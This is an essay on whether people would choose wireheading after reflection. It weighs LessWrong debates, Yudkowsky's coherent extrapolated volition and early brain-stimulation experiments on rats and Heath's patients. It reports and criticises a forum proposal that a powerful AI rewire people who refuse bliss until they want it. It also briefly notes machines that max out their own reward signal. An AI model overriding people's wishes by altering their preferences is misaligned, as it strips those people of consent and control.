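# Would People Choose Wireheading on Reflection? Pleasure, Extrapolated Values and the Claim That Stated Values Are Signalling

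## The claim that people would choose wireheading if they understood themselves

Wireheading is the production of pleasure by acting directly on the brain, without the events that normally cause it. An electrode or a drug might do this briefly, but the philosophical debate is mostly about a permanent version, in which a person spends the rest of their life in intense pleasure. The word comes from experiments in which researchers put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current themselves. According to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, some of the rats kept pressing the button until they died of hunger or thirst. AI researchers also use the word for a machine that sets its own reward signal to the maximum instead of doing its task, which is a separate problem from whether a person would choose wireheading.

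People go to great trouble for pleasure, but they mostly turn it down when offered it without limit. In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, Luke Muehlhauser (2011) described an offer he used to make, in which scientists connect your brain to a machine that gives you pleasure beyond orgasm for the rest of an abnormally long life, then launch you and the machine into deep space at close to the speed of light so that nobody can ever interfere. He reported that most people say no, but gave no count. On a related question, *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* cites a survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers in which only 16 percent of 79 people said they would plug into the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine".

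Nozick's experience machine differs from wireheading because it supplies a whole simulated life, not just a feeling of pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces the passage in which the user experiences living out their "fondest dreams" and forgets ever having plugged in. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, used the phrase "pure pleasure machine" for a device that supplies only the feeling. Someone who turns down a simulated life full of apparent friends and triumphs will probably, but not certainly, turn down the feeling alone. The experience machine deceives its user, whereas a wirehead need not believe anything false, so a person who objects only to deception could refuse the machine and accept wireheading.

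The refusals may be insincere or poorly informed. Weijers also gave 82 people a modified scenario designed to remove distractions from the original, and asked whether a man called Boris should choose the machine life. This time 54.5 percent said he should. Weijers concluded that intuitions about the machine give no strong reason to reject hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life go well for the person living it.

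Economists distinguish a stated preference, which is what a person says they want or would choose, from a revealed preference, which is what their actual choices imply. Nobody sells lifelong bliss, so refusals of it are stated preferences. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought such statements "next to worthless". The commenter pointed to the hold the online game World of Warcraft has on its players, and predicted that the streets would empty if experience machines were easy to get.

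A more suspicious reading is that the refusal is signalling, meaning speech or behaviour that serves to convince others that one has some quality, whether or not one is aware of it. A man who says he would rather have real friends than endless bliss is partly presenting himself as a good friend. He may also be describing a final value (forum writers say "terminal value"), something he wants for its own sake. It is hard to tell signalling from a final value, so defenders of wireheading often appeal to extrapolated values, meaning what a person would want if they were better informed, thought more clearly and were more like the person they wish to be.

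### "Welcome to Heaven"

In January 2010, a user called denisbider published "Welcome to Heaven", one of the bluntest cases for wireheading, on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The forum's users were debating what a "friendly AI", a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than humans that acts for humanity's benefit, should do. The user had noticed that people in these debates shied away from wireheading as an answer and rarely gave a better reason than that it clearly wasn't what anyone wanted. In the post, denisbider argued that this wasn't clear.

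The post opens with three kinds of meaning that a person can pursue: exploring complexity that already exists, in nature or in other people's creations; creating new complexity for oneself and others to explore; and seeking pleasure, with wireheading as its ultimate form. denisbider then reduces the first two to pleasure, arguing that people get an enjoyable mental process out of them. An AI able to rewire brains could, on this account, produce the same process, such as a physicist's delight in discovery, without the person exploring or creating anything.

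denisbider's next argument is about efficiency. It is addressed to utilitarians, who judge actions by how much good they bring about, and in particular to those who accept the LessWrong slogan "shut up and multiply", which means doing the arithmetic on outcomes and acting on the answer even if it feels wrong. denisbider argues that they should want the AI to spend every available resource on creating as many beings as possible and keeping each of them in permanent, ultimate enjoyment. The enjoyment could be of any type, including the explorer's and the creator's, but the most efficient way to produce any type is to stimulate the brain, or whatever serves as a brain, directly. If only enjoyment matters, a simulated world full of discoveries would be as good for the person inside it as an electrode that produced the same enjoyment, but running the simulation would use resources that could have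 kept more creatures blissful.

One commenter pointed out that this arithmetic requires caring about everybody, adding up welfare across all beings, counting only pleasure, and seeing no loss in replacing one being with another that is equally happy. Another replied that rival theories have equally strange implications. A utilitarian who cares about average happiness should want a single, extremely happy being, probably not a human, and one who cares about satisfying preferences might replace humanity with creatures whose preferences are easy to satisfy.

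denisbider argues that people recoil from wireheading because the aversion suits the present world, where pleasure can be a trap. People must now explore and create, or suffer for failing to master their environment. Once an AI masters the environment for everyone, denisbider argues, pleasure is no longer a trap and the aversion is no longer useful. denisbider sees little difference between the result and the heaven that Christians hope to reach.

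denisbider would not accommodate people who still refuse, because giving them an environment to play in would use up resources that could sustain more creatures in bliss. They wouldn't feel bad for long, denisbider adds, since the AI could modify their preferences until they wanted the bliss.

If the AI has to alter people before they want bliss, then bliss was not what they wanted, and nothing in the post shows that they would have come to want it by thinking. denisbider argues that wireheading is best. In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular contributor, raised the question of what people would want on reflection. He pointed out that most utilitarians on the forum cared about satisfying people's preferences, not maximizing pleasure. But he asked how people who rejected wireheading could know that they preferred to do without it when they had never tried it. He suggested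 that a friendly AI might work out what they would want if they knew how it felt, and conclude that they truly preferred wireheading.

One commenter answered that the experience might be as good as possible and still not be worth having, because they wanted to go on being someone who thinks and does things, even if that made them less happy. Wei Dai replied that a person who has never felt much pain might mistakenly agree to a year of torture in exchange for a year of thinking and doing things. He suggested that someone who has never felt extreme pleasure might be making a similar mistake by turning down wireheading. In the same thread, he wrote that people know too little about pleasure and preference to decide whether wireheading is the best life available.

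### The argument in five steps

Joining denisbider's explanation of the revulsion to Wei Dai's appeal to better-informed wishes gives the following argument:

1. What counts is what people would want on reflection, not what they say now.
2. Their refusal of wireheading comes from signalling, habit or ignorance.
3. Reflection would remove these influences.
4. What remains is the desire for pleasure.
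5. So people's extrapolated values favour wireheading.

The explanations in step 2 come from different writers. *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), an essay on the blog Qualia Computing, suggests the signalling explanation, that hedonism has low status perhaps only because rejecting it makes a person look intellectually sophisticated. In *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012), Jeff Kaufman leaned towards habit. At first, pleasure from an electrode seemed to him worth much less than pleasure from music or company. But he thought people might look down on the pleasure of drugs only because drugs tend to damage lives, and would then have no reason to look down on a harmless version.

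*Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay in favour of using biotechnology to abolish suffering, attributes revulsion at wireheading to natural selection. It argues that highs and lows that were about nothing would have been useless to an organism's genes, so evolution attached feelings to thoughts about the world. One result is disgust at the prospect of becoming like an undignified rat at a lever. Outsiders also imagine that endless bliss would be monotonous, but according to the essay, stimulation of the pleasure centres never becomes dull. The essay favours a future in which genetic engineering gives people lifelong well-being and leaves them active, curious and fond of each other. It does not recommend electrodes, which it treats as a crude stopgap.

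These writers offer hypotheses about where the feeling comes from, but none of them measured how much of the refusal their hypothesis explains. The argument works only if signalling, habit and ignorance together explain nearly all of it. If they explain three quarters, the remaining quarter may simply be a preference for something other than pleasure.

Two commenters on "Welcome to Heaven" illustrate the difficulty. The first disliked the thought of wireheading but attributed most of that resistance to the good a wirehead leaves undone, and would accept wireheading in a world where everything worth doing would get done just as well anyway. The second saw wireheading as equivalent to suicide. When pressed on whether the good of society was the real objection, this commenter thought it over and could imagine agreeing only in a world where their dealings with other people did unavoidable harm,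 and even then reluctantly. Step 2 fits the first commenter fairly well, since the resistance depends on circumstances that an AI might abolish, but it fits the second much less well.

The inference from step 3 to step 4 is even weaker. Learning that a value began as a signal may not change the value. A woman who took up the violin to impress people can learn this about herself and still love the violin. Removing people's bad reasons for refusing bliss also wouldn't leave them with only a desire for pleasure, unless they valued nothing else to begin with. Evolution gave people both their liking for pleasure and their disgust at the lever-pressing rat, so an evolutionary origin can't by itself discredit only the disgust.

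One way to connect wanting with pleasure is to define pleasure as the experience of getting what one wants, so that anyone who wants anything wants pleasure. Muehlhauser replied that wanting and liking use separate but overlapping pathways in the brain, so how they are related is an empirical question.

### Good for people, chosen by people, forced on people

If all five steps hold, then people would choose wireheading on reflection. It does not follow that wireheading is good for them or that anyone may impose it on them, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating these three claims as one.

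A hedonist thinks that wireheading is good for people because of how it feels, whatever they want. One commenter on denisbider's post argued similarly that a person with unusual wiring might value states of horrible agony, but the agony would still be bad. On this view, whether people would choose wireheading on reflection is irrelevant to whether it is good for them. A thing can also be good for a person who would never choose it. For example, a mother might believe that a life of bliss would be best for her but refuse it because her children need her. If a person did choose wireheading after full reflection, a philosopher who thinks that a good life requires friendship and accomplishment could still judge that they had chosen badly.

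Even if people would choose wireheading if they understood themselves, forcing it on them would need a separate justification. In the discussion of Kaj Sotala (2010), *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, a reply to Wei Dai, one participant held that rewiring a person's brain is acceptable only with informed consent, given beforehand. If Wei Dai chose the wire, this participant might think he was missing out on a lot, but would have no more right to disconnect him by force than Wei Dai had to connect other people. Wei Dai answered that he had never mentioned forcing anyone, and asked whether the participant had confused his position with denisbider's. He had claimed only that people who don't know what wireheading feels like shouldn't be so sure that they would refuse it.

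Sotala also gave an example that bears on the use of force, in which someone is rewired to feel excruciating pain and compulsively seek to stay in it. Afterwards they would fight to keep their condition, but hardly anyone would say that this made the operation acceptable. The example is a damaging objection to denisbider's proposal to deal with refusers by changing what they want. It is a weaker objection to Wei Dai, who asked what people would want if they knew more but were otherwise the same.

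The setting made it easy to confuse the claims. LessWrong's users were asking what a powerful AI should do on humanity's behalf, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have such an AI act on the extrapolated wishes on which humanity agrees. If that AI were in charge, discovering what people would want would come close to deciding what happens to them. In ordinary life, being certain that a friend would love skydiving doesn't give someone the right to force the friend to jump.

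Steps 1 and 3 depend partly on how extrapolation works. The theory that stated values are signals bears on step 2, and if it is even partly right, step 3 also depends on whether people's professed ideals or their hidden motives should prevail on reflection. Surveys on the experience machine test step 2, and actual choices about pleasure test steps 2 and 4. Experiments on brain stimulation and the old dispute over whether all desire aims at pleasure bear on step 4. Whether real relationships and achievements matter in themselves bears on step 4 too, and on the separate claim that wireheading is good for people.

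## How extrapolation works and whether it leads to wireheading

### The well-informed adviser

People often want things because they are mistaken about them. A walker may want to take the left-hand path because she thinks it leads to the hut, when it leads to a cliff. Philosophers who think a good life consists in getting what one wants usually exclude such wants and count the ones a person would have if they knew the facts.

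Henry Sidgwick considered an early version of this idea in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), where a man's good is whatever he would desire now if he correctly foresaw where every course open to him would lead. In 1979 Richard Brandt based a form of utilitarianism on what people would desire if they were fully informed. His test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, was whether a desire would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. But a fully informed person has different needs from an ignorant one. A tourist lost in Lisbon needs a map, for example, but wouldn't need one if she knew everything about the city. For this reason, Peter Railton asked in 1986 what the informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. Philosophers call this informed version an ideal adviser.

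According to Norlin (1995), in a review of a paper on these theories by the philosopher Connie Rosati, the adviser must be able to imagine the person's possible lives as well as understand them intellectually. This matters for wireheading because someone can accept that it would feel better than anything they have known and still be unable to imagine it.

None of these definitions mentions pleasure. If a person cares only about how their life feels, their adviser will recommend the electrode. If they also care whether their children are fed, the adviser will take that into account. Sidgwick was a hedonist, but he needed further arguments to support hedonism.

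It is also not obvious why informed wants should count for more than actual ones. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quotes an objection that David Enoch made in 2005. We check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with flat batteries would be as good as any other. Similarly, if wanting something makes it good for you, there seems to be no reason to correct the want first. This is awkward for a defender of wireheading. The natural reason to trust reflection is that it helps people see what is good whether or not they want it. If that is pleasure, then the case for wireheading rests on hedonism, and the appeal to reflection is only supporting evidence.

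### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky wanted a version of the idea that a machine could carry out, at least approximately. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduced it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky thought that handing over box A would not really help Fred, and he gave four ways of saying why:

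1. Fred would be happier with box B.
2. He would look back on choosing A with regret, and on choosing B with satisfaction.
3. He wanted the diamond, and asked for A only because he thought the diamond was in it.
4. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

All four statements are true in the diamond case, but with wireheading the first two can be true while the last two are false. A woman who refuses the wire would be happier with it and, depending on how the device works, might look back without regret. But she did not refuse because she wanted whatever feels best and guessed wrongly about where to find it, and whether she would choose differently if she knew more is the question in dispute.

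Yudkowsky called what Fred would choose after such corrections his "volition", and the procedure for working it out a "dynamic". He warned that a procedure doesn't extrapolate anyone's volition just because its designer says so. For example, someone could imagine a potted plant in Fred's place and decode the waving of its leaves, but the result wouldn't be Fred's volition.

Two clauses of the proposal concern groups, covering how people would grow up together and where their wishes agree. The others describe what each person would want after learning more, thinking faster and becoming more like the person they wish to be.

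The diamond example shows the effect of knowing more. Thinking faster would help someone who wants to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week of thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Neither change alters what the person ultimately wants. Both changes would help someone who refused wireheading only because they expected the bliss to wear off.

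The clause about the people we wish we were goes further, because it can remove desires. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition. Because a person's own ideals set the direction of the change, someone who wishes they were less greedy for pleasure would move away from wireheading, and someone who longs to be free of striving might move towards it.

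The phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" also adds a filter. Before counting a desire, the AI would check whether the person wants it counted. A smoker could exclude the craving for cigarettes, and anyone could likewise exclude, in advance, the craving that an electrode would give them.

The order of the questions matters too. Yudkowsky pointed out that you can't ask how you would define a made-up quality, "flongy", if you were flongier. You have to use your present judgment to decide what would count as an improvement, and then have the improved version of you judge again. By the same reasoning, an AI can't find out how much bliss matters to someone by consulting a version of them who is already blissful.

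Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is high when the outcome is random or too hard to predict, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person. At short distance, they would readily agree once it was explained. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it looked obvious in hindsight, and at long distance, they couldn't make sense of it.

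Suppose an AI predicts that a very distant version of you would want bliss. Yudkowsky discussed a similar case, in which there is an 80 percent probability that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but was probably a good reason to stop people from destroying it. His rule was that distant selves should be able to forbid things more easily than they can require them. Under that rule, a distant self's desire for bliss would not justify putting an electrode in anyone's head. In the same paper, however, Yudkowsky came to see the rule as a feature of a pleasant society that the initial design might have to omit, because a system that always requires compromise is hard to revise.

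The paper contains no argument about pleasure as such, though it lists happiness among the things Yudkowsky values, along with love, fairness, self-reliance and juvenile mischief. The closest it comes to wireheading is a reference to *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots keep people alive and free from all pain and distress but disregard their liberty. Yudkowsky regarded that future as lost. He thought that human psychology has hundreds of drives, and that an AI working from a list of ten would override the rest. Similar worries about complexity led Muehlhauser and a co-author to recommend that people designing ethics for machines look to theories based on ideal preferences.

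Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement from a website that explained ideas about AI, discusses bliss more directly. It considers letting an AI simply predict what people will think in a thousand years. One objection is that by then everyone might have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their own brains. The article also gives examples of unhelpful ways to feed someone, such as giving vegetarians pepperoni pizza because it would taste best to them.

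Yudkowsky evidently didn't expect extrapolation to lead to wireheading, but his definition allows it. He accepted that if some moral argument would convince every human who heard it with an open mind, extrapolation would arrive at that argument's conclusion. He doubted that any such argument existed. If there were one for hedonism, extrapolation would lead to wireheading or something close to it.

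### Does learning how bliss feels correct a person or change them?

Wei Dai's suggestion that people might accept wireheading if they knew how it felt relies on the clause about knowing more. Kaj Sotala at first took him to mean that people would want to be wireheads once they were wireheads. In *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, Sotala argued that this would prove nothing. Because liking and wanting are separable, a surgeon could produce a wirehead who craved more, one who didn't care whether the pleasure continued, or one who enjoyed every minute and wanted it to stop. Sotala held that if someone wants an experience only after having it, the experience has changed them rather than revealed a mistake.

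Sotala's case of "anti-wireheading", in which a person is rewired to feel agony and to seek it, tests the view that wanting a state once you are in it shows you were wrong to refuse it. If that view were right, this person would have been wrong to refuse agony before the rewiring.

Wei Dai replied that his argument didn't depend on what people want after rewiring. He listed eight ways wants can change, mostly taken from another commenter. Three seemed acceptable to him: resolving a question of logic, updating on new evidence and correcting a past error of computation. He rejected two: making a new error and suffering unintended physical changes such as brain damage. He thought forgetting, deliberate physical changes and anything not on the list could be acceptable or not, depending on the case.

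He argued that learning what wireheading feels like is new evidence. An AI applying the same test to anti-wireheading would ask what you would want if you knew how the agony felt, and you would obviously refuse. This reply answers the agony case well, without assuming that pleasure is the only thing worth having, and it leaves open what people would say about bliss.

Sotala then asked what sort of knowledge this would be. Abstract knowledge can change people's choices. For example, people choosing a home tend to underestimate how much a long commute will affect their happiness and overestimate the effect of extra space, and someone who learns this may choose a different home. But people who refuse wireheading already know in the abstract that nothing would feel better. Knowledge of how something feels is harder to supply, because remembering happiness doesn't make a person as happy as they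 were. The memory may bring longing, bitterness or nothing in particular. Sotala thought that if an AI added only the memory, with no emotional pull, it would be storing a known fact in a different format, and the person's preferences would stay the same.

Wei Dai answered with an example in which you choose between two ice cream flavours, having tasted neither. You choose the red one because you like red, but an AI predicts that you would choose the blue one if you knew how they tasted. He suggested that you would surely switch. He added that you can know something is the best without knowing how good it is.

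Sotala agreed that he would switch, because he had wanted nice ice cream all along and the AI had told him where to find it. But if he had wanted the best ice cream that wasn't blue, the information would have made no difference. The same is true for somebody who wants the best possible life, as long as the enjoyment doesn't come from wireheading. Sotala conceded that learning exactly how much better bliss would be might sway a few people.

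In the wireheading case, "not from a wire" may be shorthand for things people care about a good deal, such as having friends who exist, even though the corresponding condition about blue ice cream sounds silly and one commenter called the wireheading preference neurotic. Sotala's claim about the stripped memory is weaker, because a memory of bliss with no pull at all doesn't seem to contain what Wei Dai was asking about. But if the AI has to add some pull, somebody must decide how much, and too much would turn the memory into a craving.

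One commenter on the post compared a person who refuses sushi, gives in to a friend, and eats it happily ever after with a committed vegetarian who is forced to eat beef, likes it so much that he can't stop, and is miserable about it. Only the first seems to have been mistaken. Another commenter said wireheading differs from the sushi case because the person who avoids sushi wrongly expects it to taste bad, whereas the person who avoids wireheading correctly expects enormous pleasure. Wei Dai's best answer is that people who avoid wireheading may be badly wrong about the amount of pleasure, even though they are right about the kind of feeling.

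### Can one mind compare bliss with the rest of a life?

Even if felt knowledge is legitimate evidence, somebody has to weigh it. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. As *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument, some experiences may give information that can only be learned by having them, so a fully informed judge would have to live the lives being compared. There are two ways to arrange this.

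A serial judge lives each possible life in turn and remembers them all, so each life affects how the judge experiences the next. A judge who has just had a century of bliss won't experience an ordinary Sunday with friends as the actual person would. An amnesiac judge forgets each life before starting another and recovers all the memories at the end. But this judge may reach one verdict during the life of bliss and a different one during the life with friends, and needs a rule for combining them. If the rule gives most weight to the most intense experience, the judge will choose bliss because of that rule.

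Sobel also suggested that the judge might go mad, or might find the actual person's life so pathetic by comparison as to wish them dead. Gwern dismissed these worries as treating an idealized judge too much like a human being. The second worry is still relevant to wireheading, since a judge who had just experienced bliss might find everything else unbearable merely because of the contrast.

David Velleman raised a related difficulty for Brandt in 1988, which is that the same facts will move a person differently depending on how they are presented. A brain scan, a poem and ten seconds of electrical brain stimulation might all represent bliss accurately. Requiring the adviser to be fully and vividly informed doesn't settle which representation to use.

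Gwern's main answer to Sobel is that the argument requires a judge who never errs, which no moral theory could supply. A judge who only has to be fairly reliable can cope with some distortion. Stephen Campbell, whom Gwern surveys, proposed comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. A commenter on the post observed that some comparisons are easy, since a day reading a good book is better than a day being beaten up by baboons. Comparing permanent bliss with a full human life is not so easy. Another commenter thought that if some well-informed versions of a person recommended one life and some another, which Yudkowsky would call spread, the two lives might not be comparable.

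Anton Tupa, whom Gwern also discusses, replied instead that a judge could assess a life from facts about it without adopting its point of view. He doubted that knowing what an experience is like is "evaluative in any important sense". This would answer Sobel's objection to the ideal adviser, but it would weaken Wei Dai's argument, which depends on the feel of bliss making a difference. Wei Dai needs a position between Sobel's and Tupa's, on which people learn something about value from experience that they can't learn from the facts, and remember enough of it to make a fair comparison.

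Rosati objected, as Norlin reports, that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Supporters of desire-based theories commonly share this intuition. As *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* puts it, the ends by which we judge a life shouldn't be completely alien to the person living it. A version of you who has lived through every kind of bliss may be so different from you that its advice has no more authority over you than a stranger's. Rosati also complained that these theories identify people with their present motives, when they may hold ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied that the theory can treat ideals as part of a person's motivation. Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were has a similar effect. If a person tempted by wireheading had always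 hoped to be someone who would turn it down, that hope would count for something.

### Making people welcome bliss

denisbider's way of dealing with refusals was to change the preferences behind them. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, examined this move as a problem for preference utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that satisfies preferences the most. One can satisfy a preference by changing the world to suit it, or by changing the preference to suit the world. The second is sometimes reasonable. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star and no singing lessons will help, her parents might do well to interest her in painting.

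One objection is that people also have preferences about their preferences, and may not want anyone to interfere with them. Zinke's answer is to change these higher-order preferences first, starting with the highest, so that no preference is violated at any stage. This shows that a theory that counts only satisfied preferences gives people little protection against such changes.

Zinke then imagined a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case. For example, if the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, the machine's users would strongly want that to have been the day. Derek Parfit imagined a milder version, in which someone injects you with an addictive drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and then supplies all the doses you need. To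 block such cases, Zinke suggested a rule that we satisfy the preferences people actually have and change them only when they can't be satisfied. But the rule seems to rest on respect for a person's autonomy, which has no natural place in preference utilitarianism.

The fact that rewired people would welcome bliss is also no argument for it, because the machine could make them welcome anything. An AI could leave them in their present jobs and houses, without electrodes, and make them want that instead. denisbider would presumably reply that bliss is still better because of how it feels, but that is simply a hedonist argument.

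*The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper about a similar device, asks whether to judge a change of desires by the desires a person has before it or after it. Judging by the earlier desires makes almost every change look like a mistake, including growing up. Judging by the later ones favours those that are easiest to satisfy, and the easiest of all is a desire for what is already happening. The paper also considers requiring new desires to fit coherently with old ones. This requirement would keep people out of the machine, but it is too strict about growing up, since an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of a five-year-old's. It is also too lenient about people like Stalin, whose desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires.

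The paper's own solution is that some things are more worth desiring than others, and that satisfying a desire does a person more good when its object is worth desiring. This is plausible, but it gives up the idea that a person's wants alone determine what is good for them. A hedonist could accept this solution and argue that only pleasure is worth desiring for itself.

### One person, four procedures

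Suppose a woman named Ruth refuses wireheading because she expects the bliss to become dull, finds the thought of an electrode degrading, and wants to finish restoring a wooden boat with her brother.

First, the AI gives Ruth only facts, namely that the bliss won't fade, the operation is safe and her brother will manage without her. This removes her first reason for refusing and perhaps part of her second. She still refuses because she wants to restore the boat, and no fact about electrodes shows that it isn't worth restoring. If she had cared about the boat only because it gave her pleasant weekends, the facts alone would have led her to accept.

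Under the second procedure, Ruth also learns how the bliss feels. Suppose that restoring the boat with her brother is worth 200 units of value to her. Her present life contains 10 units of pleasure, and she guesses that wireheading would bring 100. A gain of 90 isn't enough, so she refuses. Then she learns that the true figure is 1,000. If she values pleasure in proportion to its amount, she gains 990 and should accept. But if extra pleasure matters less and less to her, and no amount of it could be worth more than 150, she should still refuse. Ruth already valued pleasure in one of these ways before the AI showed her anything, so in principle the experience could inform her without changing what she cares about. In practice, the AI would have to convey 1,000 units of pleasure without leaving her with a craving, and nobody in the debate explained how to do that.

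The third procedure is to alter Ruth's brain so that she feels the bliss and wants it to continue, and then ask her opinion. She is certain to favour wireheading, but a different alteration would have made her just as certain to favour agony, so her answer is evidence about the alteration rather than about Ruth.

In the fourth, the AI makes only changes that Ruth approves in advance, as one commenter on Sotala's post proposed. She agrees to lose her false beliefs and her squeamishness, but refuses anything that would make her indifferent to her brother. If she also agrees to learn how bliss feels, the result depends on the same sums as before. Otherwise she keeps refusing. Sotala warned that asking for consent has pitfalls, since a person already rewired to seek agony would not consent to a cure.

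The fourth procedure could also lead to wireheading through a series of small changes. The commenter who called the refusal neurotic argued that people would welcome most small improvements to their minds, and that each one would make the next look attractive, until they were just short of total wireheading and could see that it was the right choice. If each new version of Ruth approves only the next change, she may end up in a state that the original Ruth would have refused. Requiring the original Ruth to approve the whole series would prevent this, but the same rule, applied when Ruth was five, would have let her veto most of what she now cares about.

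## What stimulating the brain does to pleasure and desire

An AI could rewire Ruth so that she craved the electrode without enjoying it. In the experiments that gave wireheading its name, rats and a few people went to great lengths to keep a current flowing into their brains. They too may have craved the current without enjoying it, though writers on both sides of the debate have usually assumed that it must feel wonderful.

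### Rats at the lever

In 1953 James Olds, an experimental psychologist with hardly any training in surgery, tried to place an electrode in the midbrain of a rat at Donald Hebb's laboratory in Montreal. The electrode ended up much further forward, as Norgren (2015) recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*. Olds let the rat wander about a table top and switched on the current whenever it visited a particular corner. The rat kept going back there, and when he began rewarding a different spot, it came to prefer that one.

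Peter Milner, the graduate student who was teaching Olds the surgery, built a box in which a rat could press a bar to give itself the current. They published the results in 1954. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region towards the front of the brain, spent 75 to 92 percent of their time pressing when the bar delivered current and 6 to 21 percent when it didn't, according to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. Norgren points out that psychologists of the time took reinforcement to mean reward and reward to mean pleasure, and that the public soon associated Olds with the discovery of pleasure in the brain.

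In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reported that rats stepped on an unrewarded pedal about 25 times in their first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. When each step delivered up to half a second of current to a rewarding spot in the brain, the rate rose to at least 200 an hour. It often reached 5,000 with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus, a structure near the base of the brain, and 7,000 at one site in the midbrain. In an early survey of 76 sites, rats worked for current at 36, avoided it at 11 and were indifferent at the rest.

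Olds considered whether confinement in a small box was making the rats press compulsively. To test this, he had hungry rats run a maze, some for food and some for brain stimulation. The rats running for stimulation averaged more than 100 seconds on their first run of day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on their first runs of the next three days. They had received no current earlier on those days, so they must have remembered where to find it.

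In another test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. The experimenters strengthened the foot shock until the rat stopped crossing. Well-fed rats put up with much stronger shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal.

One rat pressed a pedal to stimulate its brain more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Results like this are behind the claim in *Wirehead Hedonism* that stimulating the pleasure centres never becomes dull. But the effect depends on where the electrode is. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for one hour or all day. Olds thought that such rats became satiated. *Wireheading* (Taylor, 2012), a student paper on selling brain-stimulation devices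 to consumers, cites a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and a co-author for the story of rats that keep pressing the lever until they starve.

There is a little evidence that the current felt good. Norgren notes that in 1936 Erna and Frederic Gibbs stimulated more than 400 sites in the brains of awake cats, and that three of those sites produced purring. All three were in the part of the hypothalamus where rats later pressed fastest for stimulation. But cats also purr when they are hurt, so I don't think purring alone shows that they felt pleasure.

 

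### What Robert Heath's patients reported

People can describe what electrical brain stimulation feels like. In 1950 physicians at Tulane University in New Orleans, led by the psychiatrist Robert Heath, began using it on patients, at first to treat schizophrenia. The programme lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients (Baumeister, 2000, *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*).

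Heath's best-known subject was patient B-19, a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and a history of depression and drug abuse. Heath gave him a button that stimulated his septal area. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* reports that he pressed it 1,200 times in one three-hour period, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions, and protested whenever the staff took it away. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. His fastest recorded pace was far below that of a rat with a well-placed electrode.

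Heath's paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two other patients who pressed the button at high rates for reasons other than pleasure. Heath also told the journalists Judith Hooper and Dick Teresi, whom Taylor quotes, that people don't stimulate themselves constantly while they feel good, and that the current has a big effect only when they are depressed. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reports that B-19 had spent years in and out of hospital with suicidal depression. Pressing the button may have brought someone in that state more relief than bliss, and a contented person wouldn't have that reason to press it.

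The title of that paper reflects the experiment's other purpose, which was to make B-19 heterosexual. Heath showed him a pornographic film, then paid a prostitute $50 to have sex with him while the electrodes were running. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Heath maintained that the treatment had worked, but the neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused him of working without controls and "reading what he wanted into the data", as Scientific American reports.

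In 1963 Heath's group published a self-stimulation experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The researchers kept changing which electrodes his lever and button controlled, including some "aversive" ones. In *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, Koivuniemi and Otto (2014) point out that the published account never mentions his consent, and class the experiment as mind control. Heath's patients gained little medically. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, a 2021 review, describes poor results in schizophrenia and high early rates of complications such as infections and seizures. The reports of pleasure are weaker evidence because they came from ill people who depended on an investigator with a theory to prove.

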